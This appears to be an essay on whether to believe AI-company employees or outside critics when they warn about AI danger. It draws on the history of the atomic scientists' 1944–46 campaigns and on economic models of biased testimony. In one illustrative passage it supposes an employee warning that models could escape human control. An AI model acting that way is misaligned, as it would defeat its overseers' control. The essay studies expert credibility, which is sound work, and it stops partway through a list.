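# Industry-employed AI researchers and independent atomic scientists as voices of warning

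## The two groups of experts and the question of who can warn

The atomic scientists were physicists, chemists and engineers who campaigned on nuclear policy after 1945. Most had worked on the wartime project that built the first atomic bombs. Commentators on artificial intelligence often hold them up as a model because they knew the bomb better than anyone and told the public how dangerous it was. Many of the people with comparable knowledge of the most capable AI systems work for the companies that build and sell them. Some of these employees also warn the public. How much the public should believe them, compared with critics outside the companies, depends on each speaker's position as well as on the facts about the technology.

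### The atomic scientists

The Manhattan Project was the US Army's secret programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. It grew out of a 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein, urged by the physicist Leo Szilard, told President Roosevelt that such a weapon was possible and that Germany might get it first. John Mark Hansen, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, tells part of the story in *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity* (The Atlantic, 2023). On 2 December 1942, scientists at Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, the "Met Lab", produced the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. By 1943 the main work had moved to Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos, leaving the Chicago scientists time to argue about what the government should do with the bomb. The two bombs the United States dropped on Japan in August 1945 killed 150,000 to 220,000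 people.

Project scientists founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists that November and renamed it the Federation of American Scientists in 1946. It lobbied for civilian rather than military control of atomic energy and is now a think tank in Washington. Met Lab scientists started a magazine, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, in 1945 and edited it on the Chicago campus. Since 1947 its cover has carried the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close its editors think the world is to catastrophe. The international Pugwash Conferences began in July 1957, when 22 scientists met at a lodge in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss the nuclear danger. The conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with one of their founders, the physicist Joseph Rotblat.

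### Frontier AI companies and their researchers

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable AI models. This takes enormous amounts of computing power, and the companies control most of what a researcher would need.

A researcher at an AI company is an ordinary private employee. Pay usually combines a salary with company shares, or units that behave like shares, which the employee earns over several years. Shares already earned are called vested equity, and their value depends on how the company does. The researcher signs a nondisclosure agreement, which forbids revealing the company's confidential information. Some companies have also used non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of the company even when it is based on public facts. A researcher who resigns generally loses access to the company's computing power, which has no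 substitute for many kinds of experiment.

### Three meanings of "independent"

People who call an expert independent may have any of three things in mind, and it helps to ask about them separately.

- Knowledge: has the speaker worked with the technology at first hand? In AI this increasingly means having trained or tested the newest models, including models that the company has not released.
- Freedom to speak: can the speaker say what they know without breaking a contract or a law, or losing their job? For an atomic scientist the main constraint was the security clearance, the government's permission to see secret information, which the government could withdraw. For an AI researcher it is mostly the contract and the employer's goodwill.
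- Stake: does the speaker gain or lose from what the audience comes to believe? The usual name for this is a conflict of interest. Money is the obvious case, but a career, a reputation or a research grant can be a stake as well.

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2023) recalls, in *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, meeting a senior person at a well-known AI startup who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50%. When Nielsen asked why, in that case, they worked there, the person answered that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". This person had both first-hand knowledge and a financial stake. By their own account, the pay kept them in the job, but it did not stop them from holding the belief or admitting it to a stranger at a party. Nielsen names neither the person nor the company, so the public cannot judge who gave the warning.

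Experts who are otherwise able to warn may still lack the freedom to speak. In the summer of 2026, 1,376 engineers and other experts at leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for a way to slow AI development. At least a quarter of them withheld their names, according to an opinion column in Deseret News (2026), whose writer took this as a sign that the message was unwelcome. That seems likely, though some signatories might have had other reasons, such as avoiding online abuse.

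An expert who does better on one test often does worse on another. First-hand knowledge of the newest models comes mostly from working at a company, and the job comes with the contract and the shares. Philbrick (2026) reported in *A new warning has us worried. Should we be?* that Jacob Coxon trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic until he resigned in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Resigning left Coxon freer to criticise, but he could no longer see what Anthropic trained next, and such knowledge goes out of date quickly because the field changes by the month.

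### Who has made the comparison, and why

Analysts have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials, but Gibbons (2026) judges in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed. Gibbons also finds many comparisons between AI developers and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory. Horowitz and Kahn's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) opens with an interviewer asking Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer. Hassabis answered by calling for an international institution to govern AI.

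Much of the nuclear analogy is about the technology or the race to build it, and employees who signed the 2026 letter used it that way. Fin Moorhouse of Google DeepMind asked for an equivalent of the control rods that governed the first reactor in 1942. Leo Gao of OpenAI spoke of a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). These claims are about how fast AI might improve itself and don't establish whether the people making them are in anything like the atomic scientists' position.

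Hansen's essay does compare the people, and he wrote it to tell AI developers what they owe the public. He argues from the Met Lab's history that nobody can take back scientific knowledge, so those who see its implications have to inform the country's leaders. Governments can still regulate its effects, he says, and civilians should make the big decisions about it through an open democratic process. He credits the Chicago scientists with acting on all these lessons by lecturing, writing, founding the *Bulletin* and helping to pass the Atomic Energy Act, which put nuclear development under a civilian agency. He objects that many of these big decisions are now made in private laboratories and executive suites. He likens a company's ownership of ideas to the Army's secrecy, since both keep from the public what it would need to decide. But he says little about what happens to a scientist who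 tries to follow the Met Lab's example from inside a company.

In Scientific American's *This Year's Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI* (2024), Y Cooper, a mathematician at the University of Notre Dame who studies how neural networks work, looks for individuals to admire. Cooper names Rotblat, described as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project even after the Nazi threat had ended, and Lise Meitner, the physicist who refused to join it. Cooper sees something of Rotblat in Ed Newton-Rex and Suchir Balaji, who resigned from Stability AI and OpenAI over the use of copyrighted material to train models, and something of Meitner in Meredith Whittaker, who spoke up inside Google in 2018 against a military drone contract. The parallels are loose, since a copyright dispute is very different from a dispute over a weapon that destroys cities, and Whittaker protested as an employee, whereas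 Meitner never joined the project. The examples are still relevant here because each person gave up a position, or put one at risk, and the public could see it.

Writers who compare AI researchers with the atomic scientists disagree about how much power the atomic scientists had. Posner (2026), in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, writes that AI engineers are raising alarms just as the Manhattan Project's scientists did, and that those scientists "felt impotent" because they had no authority to impose limits. Interconnects' *AI researchers' challenges*, a newsletter post by an AI researcher, credits scientists of that time with substantial political influence, and the summary of Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) describes their "considerable influence and agency". Dates explain much of the disagreement. Before August 1945 the scientists could appeal only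 to officials, and they failed to stop the use of the bomb on cities. In 1946 they could address Congress and the newspapers, and the law they supported passed. A comparison with "the Manhattan Project scientists" can therefore refer to insiders whose objections failed or to public campaigners who had some success, so it helps to check which a writer means.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in the center's 2023 *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that people now needed to have the conversations nuclear scientists were having before the bomb existed. But those scientists talked behind Army security, and the public learned of their conversations only afterwards.

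Others want to copy the institutions. In *Scientists inspired the right guardrails for nuclear energy*, the businessman Fadi Chehadé (2024) proposed a "Pugwash Conference for AI scientists" of no more than two dozen people. They would come from every country with advanced AI and be chosen to reassure the public that they were free of special interests, geopolitical pressure and the profit motive. His model participant is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who, in Chehadé's words, "chose to quit Google in order to speak his mind". This standard is demanding because participants must be knowledgeable, free to speak and without a stake in the matter, though two dozen might be few enough to find. Since they would have to have left the companies or never joined, the conference would depend on others to learn what the companies were doing.

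Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) is more relaxed about employment. Belfield treats AI researchers as an "epistemic community", a network of experts whose recognised competence gives them a claim to be heard on policy, and compares them with the nuclear scientists and strategists who helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. He counts their access to corporate and political decision-makers as a strength. This access surely gives researchers influence, but a good part of their access to corporate decision-makers comes from working for them, which gives a sceptical listener a reason to discount what the researchers say.

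In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 60 people from government, industry, universities, think tanks and philanthropy, and in March it published their conclusions as *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The first finding is that the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons is "informative and incomplete". The participants saw similarities in catastrophic potential, in the mix of civilian and military uses, and in very heavy spending (under $50 billion for the Manhattan Project, over $400 billion in current investment in AI data centres). The main difference they named was that states developed, paid for and still control nuclear weapons, while private firms drive and fund most AI research for commercial ends. Several participants complained that Washington's habit of invoking the Manhattan Project hides this difference. *AI and the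 A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), published in the *Bulletin*, had reached a similar view and listed private-sector leadership among the features that set AI apart.

The participants were thinking mainly about how governments can control AI. The same difference matters for who can warn about it, because the organisation that employs most of the first-hand experts now also has customers and investors. The Federation is an outside body, but it is not neutral either. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, co-hosted the meeting and paid for the report. The Federation discloses this and says that the views are the authors' own.

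In *Strange Stability*, J. Nathan Matias (2026), who studies technology and society, discusses a book of the same name by the Harvard historian Benjamin Wilson about scientists who advised the US government during the Cold War. According to Matias, Wilson charges that many of these experts argued for arms control in public while working for weapons makers in private. Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, two physicists whom later activists took as models of the independent scientist, held contracts with weapons makers. They had knowledge and a good deal of freedom to speak, but also a stake that their readers did not know about. Matias suspects that well-funded figures who tell frightening stories about AI's future may be seeking the influence and secure income that Cold War experts enjoyed, but offers no evidence about any particular AI researcher. The case of Bethe and Garwin shows that a university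 post is poor proof that a speaker has no stake, but because it dates from 1968, it cannot show that the founders of the Federation had similar contracts in 1945.

### The contrast at full strength, and two complications

A physicist in 1950 might have worked at Los Alamos and then gone back to a university. She knew the bomb because she had helped to build it, and her salary did not depend on how many bombs Congress funded. Her listeners had seen the photographs of Hiroshima, so they did not need her word that the weapon worked. An AI researcher at a frontier company in 2026 knows the newest model because he trains it, but he may not describe what he has seen if the company considers it confidential. His salary and the value of his shares depend on the model's commercial success. Calling the technology safe defends the product, while warning that it could end civilisation also tells investors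 how powerful it is. The catastrophe he fears has not happened, so his listeners depend much more on his word than the physicist's did on hers. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar who wrote a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists, thinks that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment" to settle the matter.

I

n fact the atomic scientists began in a position much like his. They were employees or contractors of a secret military programme, and everything they knew about the bomb they had learned on the job. The Army bureaucracy preferred to keep its secrets and the scientists fought it at every step, as Hansen tells it, but until Hiroshima the public heard none of the argument. Leaving the project did not release them from secrecy law. Many also stayed close to the government afterwards, as advisers, as holders of security clearances or as recipients of research money. The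 physicist of 1950 with no ties to the weapons programme existed, but it would take archival work to say how typical she was.

The other complication is that many AI researchers do not work for frontier companies. Cooper has a university post, Matias writes as one of a group of "industry-independent scientists", and Hinton gave up his job at Google. They can criticise the companies without risking a salary from them. But they have difficulty learning about new models, because a company decides which outsiders may examine a model before its release, and on what terms.

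## When to believe an expert who has a stake: the theory

When an employee of a frontier AI company and an outside critic disagree about how dangerous AI is, most listeners can't check who is right. Philosophers and economists have worked on this problem for decades, mostly with expert witnesses, job applicants and political advisers in mind.

### Goldman's tests for choosing between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice, someone who cannot rely on their own opinions in a field, could reasonably trust one expert over a rival. He compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime but can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

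- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including the degrees and jobs they have earned
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman thinks the track record may be the best of these. A novice can sometimes check it without already knowing the right answers, because some answers become obvious with time. Few people today could say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will know. A person who keeps getting such questions right in advance must know something that others don't.

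The atomic scientists did well by this test in 1945, since everyone could see that their bomb worked. AI researchers have likewise built systems that anyone can try. But both groups' records are mostly of building things, which is weaker evidence that they can forecast an arms race or the behaviour of a system that does not exist yet. Nobody can check a prediction of human extinction in time to use the result, so AI researchers can better earn this kind of trust with smaller forecasts, such as what next year's models will be able to do.

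Goldman endorses a common-sense rule about interests. If a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about a rival, and no other reason to prefer either, the novice should trust the rival more. The biased expert may not be lying, because an interest can also influence a sincere opinion. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies might have chosen to sponsor studies of their more promising drugs, which would explain some of the gap, but a reader who knew only the sponsor would still be right to treat a favourable company study with more caution.

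A bias shared by a whole field is harder for a novice to spot, because the other experts they would consult have it too. Goldman's example is a research community that habitually overstates its findings to win funding. The same concern applies to company researchers and to outsiders whose grants depend on the public taking AI risk seriously. An expert with no financial interest can still be unreliable. Mizrahi argues from psychological evidence in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices.

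### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender loses nothing by sending it and the listener can't verify it. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain the idea with a job applicant, Sally, and a firm that has one demanding job and one easy job. Sally knows her own ability, but the firm doesn't. If she prefers the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie and the firm can believe her. If the demanding job pays so well that she wants it regardless, the firm learns nothing from her claim of high ability, since she would make it either way.

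Most real cases fall between these. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who knows some quantity and a listener who acts on the speaker's report. In a simple version, when the true value is *t*, the speaker would like the listener to believe *t + b*, and both know the bias *b*. The listener can't recover the truth by subtracting *b*, because a speaker who expects the subtraction will add the same amount to the claim, and precise claims will stop being informative.

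The listener can still believe vague claims. If the speaker reports only which of a few broad ranges the value lies in, exaggerating means naming a higher range, which would push the listener further than the speaker wants. As *b* grows, the ranges have to become fewer and wider. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem holds under their corrected proof.

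Here is an illustrative version for warnings. Suppose the danger from a new AI model is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The public will take precautions equal to its best estimate of the danger, and the expert wants precautions 0.1 higher than the danger warrants. The expert can then convey at most one of two messages:

- "Low" means a danger below 0.3, and the public responds with precautions of 0.15.
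- "High" means anything above 0.3, and the public responds with 0.65.

An expert who sees a danger of exactly 0.3 wants precautions of 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses. The expert therefore has no reason to prefer either word, so the boundary is 0.3. If the bias is only 0.05, three messages become possible. If it is 0.25 or more, nothing the expert says is informative.

In this example, "low" covers a much narrower range than "high". An expert who leans towards alarm can therefore give a fairly exact reassurance but only a vague warning, and the reverse is true of an expert who leans towards reassurance.

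There are at least three reasons to be careful in applying the model to AI researchers. First, it assumes that listeners know how large the speaker's bias is, but the readers of Bethe and Garwin, for instance, did not. Second, Farrell and Rabin observe that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts, so the model probably understates how much a biased expert can communicate. Third, experts can sometimes offer more than talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and evidence that a speaker can withhold but cannot fake at the other. An employee's description of a confidential safety test is near the cheap-talk end, but publishing the test so that others can repeat it would move the claim much closer to the other end.

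*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a well-informed but biased adviser and another who shares the leader's aims but knows less. This is close to the public's choice between a company researcher and an outside critic. In the model, as the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may first do better by dropping the like-minded adviser, because that keeps the informed one truthful. The leader replaces the informed adviser only when the bias grows further. So a moderate conflict of interest isn't always reason enough to stop listening to the person who knows most.

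### Statements against interest

A statement against interest is a claim that harms the person who makes it, which makes it easier to believe. American courts normally exclude hearsay, or reports of what someone said outside court. In the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay* allows such a statement when the speaker is unavailable as a witness and the statement was so damaging to their money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In a criminal case, the court must also look for supporting circumstances if the statement exposes the speaker to prosecution.

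The U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994) limits how much credit such a speaker earns. Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car driven by Reginald Harris, who admitted he was transporting it and said it belonged to a man named Williamson. Harris later refused to testify, so a federal agent told the jury what he had said. The Court held that the hearsay exception for statements against the speaker's interest covers only remarks that themselves damage the speaker. Justice O'Connor wrote that "one of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth." Harris gave up his only real defence when he admitted he knew about the cocaine, but he may have helped himself by naming Williamson, since minor offenders who help to catch major ones often get shorter sentences.

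Listeners can judge each claim in an AI warning separately in the same way. Suppose an employee says that the company's models could escape human control, and also that the company is more careful than its rivals. The first claim may hurt the employee, but the second is good for business, and the employee's candour about the first is no reason to believe the second. Even the first claim is against the employee's interest only if it hurts the employee, and it may not if it impresses investors.

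Economists have found a similar effect in politics. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, builds on a model by Randall Calvert in which a leader can learn more from a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation than from a neutral adviser. If a habitual hawk advises against a war, the case against it is probably strong. Cukierman and Tommasi (1998), in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, use similar reasoning to explain why voters sometimes reward a party for proposing a policy that seems out of character. In both cases, the listener needs to know which way the speaker usually leans.

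Speakers who accept a personal loss to give a warning show that they are sincere, and the legal rule relies only on sincerity. But people have given up careers for false beliefs, so such a warning deserves most weight when the speaker was also in a position to know whether it was true.

### A worked example

The probabilities in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real AI researchers. Suppose the chance that a new AI system is seriously dangerous is 10% before anyone speaks. Of 1,000 such systems, 100 would be dangerous and 900 would not.

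In a hypothetical group of 1,000 systems, 100 are dangerous. An outsider with no stake warns about 80% of the dangerous systems and 20% of the others, which produces 80 correct warnings and 180 false alarms. A system that draws a warning therefore has an 80 in 260 chance of being dangerous, or about 31%, up from 10% before the warning.

An employee who profits from alarm, perhaps because it makes the product sound powerful, warns with probability 0.8 when the danger is real and 0.6 when it is not. In 1,000 cases, of which 100 involve a real danger, this employee gives 80 correct warnings and 540 false alarms. A warning therefore raises the chance that the danger is real only from 10% to 13%.

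Another employee would lose a job or shares by speaking. This person warns with probability 0.3 if the danger is real and 0.03 if it is not. Across 100 cases with real danger and 900 without, that gives 30 correct warnings and 27 false alarms, so a warning from this employee raises the chance that the danger is real from 10% to 53%.

| Speaker | Warns if danger is real | Warns if not | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after silence |
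|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no stake | 0.8 | 0.2 | 31% | 3% |
| Employee who profits from alarm | 0.8 | 0.6 | 13% | 5% |
| Employee who pays for speaking | 0.3 | 0.03 | 53% | 7% |

The two employees might work in the same office and know the same things, but their stakes run in different directions. Working for an AI company is therefore too crude a reason either to believe a warning or to dismiss it.

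The 53% figure depends on false warnings being deterred much more than true ones by what employees stand to lose by speaking. If both were reduced in the same proportion, to a probability of 0.3 for true warnings and 0.075 for false ones, an employee's warning would be exactly as credible as the outsider's, at 31%. If the probability of a false warning were 0.1 instead, it would be less credible, at 25%. A confidentiality agreement that frightens careful and careless employees equally therefore makes warnings rarer but no more credible.

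Silence, however, is stronger evidence of safety when it comes from the outsider. When the outsider says nothing, the chance of danger falls from 10% to about 3%, because an outsider would probably have spoken up about a danger. When the employee who would have suffered for speaking says nothing, it falls only to about 7%, because this person stays quiet in 70 of the 100 dangerous cases. So if a company's staff cannot speak freely, their silence is not much evidence that its systems are safe.

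Silence from someone who profits from alarm can be very informative. Suppose the employee would warn in 98 of the 100 dangerous cases, rather than 80, and still raise 540 false alarms. If the employee then stayed silent, the chance of danger would fall to about half of one percent. This is another example of Calvert's point about the biased adviser.

### Why a thousand signatures may not be a thousand witnesses

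If ten employees who profit from alarm each judged the matter separately and all gave a warning, the chance of danger in the example would rise from 10% to 66%. But colleagues rarely judge separately. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once a listener knows the guru's opinion, a follower's agreement adds no evidence, however reliable the guru is.

He proves the point with the same kind of probabilities. For two experts X and Y who both warn, the strength of the evidence is the ratio

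When two experts, X and Y, both warn of a danger, their warnings multiply the odds that the danger is real by this ratio: P(X warns | danger) × P(Y warns | X warns, danger) ÷ [P(X warns | no danger) × P(Y warns | X warns, no danger)]. Y's warning adds to the evidence from X's only if Y is more likely to join X in warning when the danger is real than when it is not.

If Y is just as likely to join X in warning when there is no danger as when there is, the two terms for Y cancel and only X's warning counts as evidence. This is true even if Y joins X only 40% of the time, as long as the rate is 40% in both cases.

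A shared motive can do the same damage even if no one copies anyone else. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some common incentive leads every employee to sign a warning whatever the facts. Otherwise, each employee judges alone and signs with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not. A single signature then raises the chance of danger to 13%, just as it did when it came from the employee who profits from alarm. But if all ten out of ten employees sign, the chance falls back to almost exactly 10%. Ten people judging alone would almost never all sign, so complete agreement is evidence of the shared motive. Open letters usually list who signed but not who declined, so readers often can't tell how complete the agreement was.

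The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, a novice may assume that experts form their views independently and count how many are on each side. Goldman disagrees, because people in the same field are often influenced by the same third parties. He thinks a second expert adds weight if they reached the conclusion by a separate route, such as a different experiment, or tested the first expert's reasons against objections the first had not considered. A few such experts can outweigh a larger group. With the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, it would help to know how many signatories had seen evidence of their own and how many relied on the same few colleagues.

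### Should the speaker matter at all?

Many people object to considering an expert's stake at all, because an argument is good or bad whoever makes it, and a paid lobbyist can be right. Asking about an AI researcher's shares can also be a way to avoid addressing what the researcher said. This objection seems correct for anyone who can follow the argument and check its premises.

Laypeople often can't do either. Goldman calls a statement "esoteric" when a novice can't tell whether it is true, and he expects such statements to make up a large part of any expert's case. The novice may also be unable to tell how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, which is often what the experts disagree about. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that settling the issue for oneself is "extremely unpromising", but doubts that novices can do much better by assessing the experts.

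The objection is weaker still when there is no argument to assess. An employee who reports that an unreleased model behaved alarmingly in a test is giving testimony, and its value depends on whether the employee saw the test and would describe it honestly. If the company publishes the test, outside researchers can examine it, and the employee's motives matter much less.

Goldman argues that novices who can't fully assess experts' arguments can still get some evidence from watching them debate. They can notice whether one expert keeps answering the other's points while the other has no reply. He warns that polished speakers can seem better informed than they are. The test can also mislead in AI, where an employee with a nondisclosure agreement may have a good reply but not be allowed to give it.

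## The Manhattan Project scientists go public, 1944 to 1946

Between 1944 and July 1945, when the atomic scientists could appeal only to officials, they made three well-documented attempts to change the government's plans for the bomb, and all three failed. Once they could speak in public, they helped defeat a government bill within a few months, but they never got the international agreement that most of them cared about more.

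Alice Kimball Smith wrote the standard history of these events, *A peril and a hope* (1965). She knew many of the people she wrote about. She taught school at Los Alamos, where her husband worked on the bomb as a metallurgist, and was later assistant editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Katherine Drueding's undergraduate thesis, *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (2004), follows the book closely and calls its detail invaluable, but finds Kimball Smith too uncritical of everyone involved.

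### Bohr's approach to Roosevelt and Churchill

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had explained the structure of the atom, escaped occupied Denmark in autumn 1943 and learned of the bomb project when he reached England. By December he was visiting Los Alamos. He wrote to Winston Churchill about the project in May 1944 (*Bohr Letter to Churchill*, 1944) and finished a memorandum for President Roosevelt in July.

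Bohr published much of his 1944 memorandum in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950). He argued that any advantage the bomb gave its first owners would be temporary, and that without an agreement on control, "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh it. In his view, ordinary inspection would not be enough, so countries would have to open their industry and military preparations to one another, which they would do only in return for a guarantee of common security. He therefore wanted the side that was ahead to raise the matter while the wartime alliance still held and before the bomb was finished. In a second memorandum, of March 1945, he added that a later approach might look like an attempt at coercion. He suggested that scientists who knew each other across borders could make the first contact, and he left the political judgement to the statesmen.

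Roosevelt met Bohr in August 1944 and seemed interested. Churchill was furious, especially at the idea of scientists talking to Soviet colleagues. He told his science adviser that Bohr "ought to be confined", according to the physicist Frank von Hippel's *Not just Oppenheimer* (2024). On 18 September the two leaders agreed on a note at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park. *Churchill's Copy of the Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* has three clauses. In the first, they rejected telling the world about the bomb with a view to international control, and said the Allies might "perhaps, after mature consideration" use it against Japan. In the second, they agreed to continue Anglo-American collaboration after the war. In the third, they ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

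Four days later Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science, whether Bohr was trustworthy. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) records the conversation. Bush vouched for him, and wrote the next day in a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that he and General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet. But Bush's summary of Bohr's proposal was badly wrong. He thought Bohr wanted to use the bomb to threaten Germany, and to have Britain and America jointly control it and keep the peace after the war. Bohr's memorandum argues for nearly the opposite. Bush also assured the president that a group of "somewhat disgruntled" physicists had stopped taking their ideas outside the project.

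In the Nuclear Museum's *Alice Kimball Smith's Interview*, recorded in 1982, Kimball Smith credits Bush and the chemist James Conant with bringing the idea of international control into official thinking. Bohr therefore had potential allies near the president, but secrecy made it hard for them to find out what he was proposing, and Roosevelt and Churchill treated him as a security problem. Bohr still stayed out of the public debate until June 1950, by his own account because he did not want to disturb the negotiations at the United Nations while they had a chance of succeeding.

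### The Franck Report and the panel's answer

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which Secretary of War Henry Stimson had set up to advise President Truman, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Arthur Compton, who directed the Met Lab in Chicago, briefed his staff the next day. The briefing set off a flurry of activity (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*), and within nine days a committee of seven had produced *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). The chairman, James Franck, was a German refugee who had joined his country's poison gas programme in the First World War. The members included Leo Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg. Eugene Rabinowitch, later the founding editor of the *Bulletin*, wrote most of the report.

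The Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) quotes the committee as expecting that other countries might have nuclear bombs within ten years. The committee thought a surprise attack on Japan would make an arms race with the Soviet Union unavoidable. It asked the government instead to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the new United Nations, and to consult them about any further use. Drueding adds that if an agreement on control looked unlikely, the committee wanted the government to consider not demonstrating the bomb at all, so that other countries would start later and have to guess whether it could work.

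Later writers often describe the report as a protest against any use of the bomb. American Diplomacy's *False Dissenters* (2001) objects that the report did not rule out a nuclear attack and even advised how the United States could use the weapon without becoming a pariah. The article blames Compton for the misunderstanding, because he gave a slanted summary of the scientists' documents when he forwarded them. The correction seems fair, since the scientists were mainly trying to prevent an arms race and much of their case concerns how an attack would look to Moscow.

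The scientists were also modest about their authority. The preamble to the Franck Report says they "do not presume to speak authoritatively" on national and international policy. They claimed instead to know the science and to have thought at length about its political effects. They had a fair case, since hardly anyone outside the project had been able to think about those effects.

Stimson's committee referred the question of a demonstration to its scientific panel: Compton, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, who headed the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley. The panel answered on 16 June that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945) also recommends telling Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it and asking for suggestions on how to cooperate, a position much closer to Bohr's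 and Franck's.

Von Hippel points out that the Interim Committee had asked the panel only whether a demonstration could end the war as effectively as bombing a city. The Franck committee had been concerned with what the Soviet Union would conclude from a surprise attack, so both groups of scientists could have been right. The panel also had little special knowledge of the question it answered. Kimball Smith recalls that even scientists at Los Alamos had very little real information about the course of the war, and that people there were uncertain and afraid of what Japan could still do. The Interim Committee confirmed its decision on 21 June.

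In a later case study, *The ferment at the met lab* (1976), Smith connects the disagreement to people's distance from the decision. Advisers close to the decision treated military use as settled, while laboratory staff thought more about the decades after the war. The Franck Report became public in early 1946, after officials had cut some passages. In *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (2012), Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, places the report in the "pre-history" of the *Bulletin*.

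### Szilard's petition

Szilard then tried to reach the president directly. He drafted a petition on 3 July and revised it by 17 July, the day after the first bomb test. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) collected about 70 signatures at the Met Lab. One published copy gives 68, while the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* gives Szilard and 68 others.

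*The Atomic Bomb*, a teaching page on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, prints the petition's two requests in full. The first was that the United States not use atomic bombs unless it had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. The second was that, if Japan did refuse, Truman weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Like the Franck Report, the petition set conditions for using the bomb rather than opposing its use outright. Nobody gathered signatures at Los Alamos, where scientists heard that Washington was already considering the matter and that they would do better to stay out of it.

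Neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before Hiroshima, according to the Nuclear Museum. A memoir by an Oak Ridge signer, hosted by Indiana University, quotes Szilard as saying he knew he could no longer dissuade the government but thought "the time had come for the scientists to go on record". The petition was secret, however, and when Knebel and Bailey told the story in *Look* magazine, in an article reprinted as *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, they could still present it as something hidden in top-secret files.

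### The May-Johnson bill

The bombing of Hiroshima made the project's scientists famous. They formed associations at Los Alamos, Chicago and Oak Ridge, but then kept quiet in public for about two months. The War Department had asked them to show "the greatest possible reserve", as Szilard wrote in *The Nation* that December. Drueding traces the request to Groves.

Meanwhile the War Department was preparing a law to govern atomic energy in peacetime. Two of its lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, wrote the draft from a proposal by Bush and Conant. Wellerstein writes in *Liminal 1946* (2013) that Groves and his colleagues assumed Congress would more or less accept what they recommended. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill on 3 October 1945, and May's committee gave it one day of hearings, on 9 October. Groves, Bush and Conant were among those who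 testified for it.

The bill would have changed the working lives of nuclear scientists in several ways:

- A part-time commission would control atomic energy, with a full-time administrator and deputy running it from day to day. Both could be serving officers.
- The commission would hold all ores, plants, technical information and patents, and it would have full power over any research involving nuclear fission, on any scale.
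- It could declare information secret at the source. Breaking a security rule could bring ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, and passing on information in order to harm the United States could bring thirty years and $300,000.

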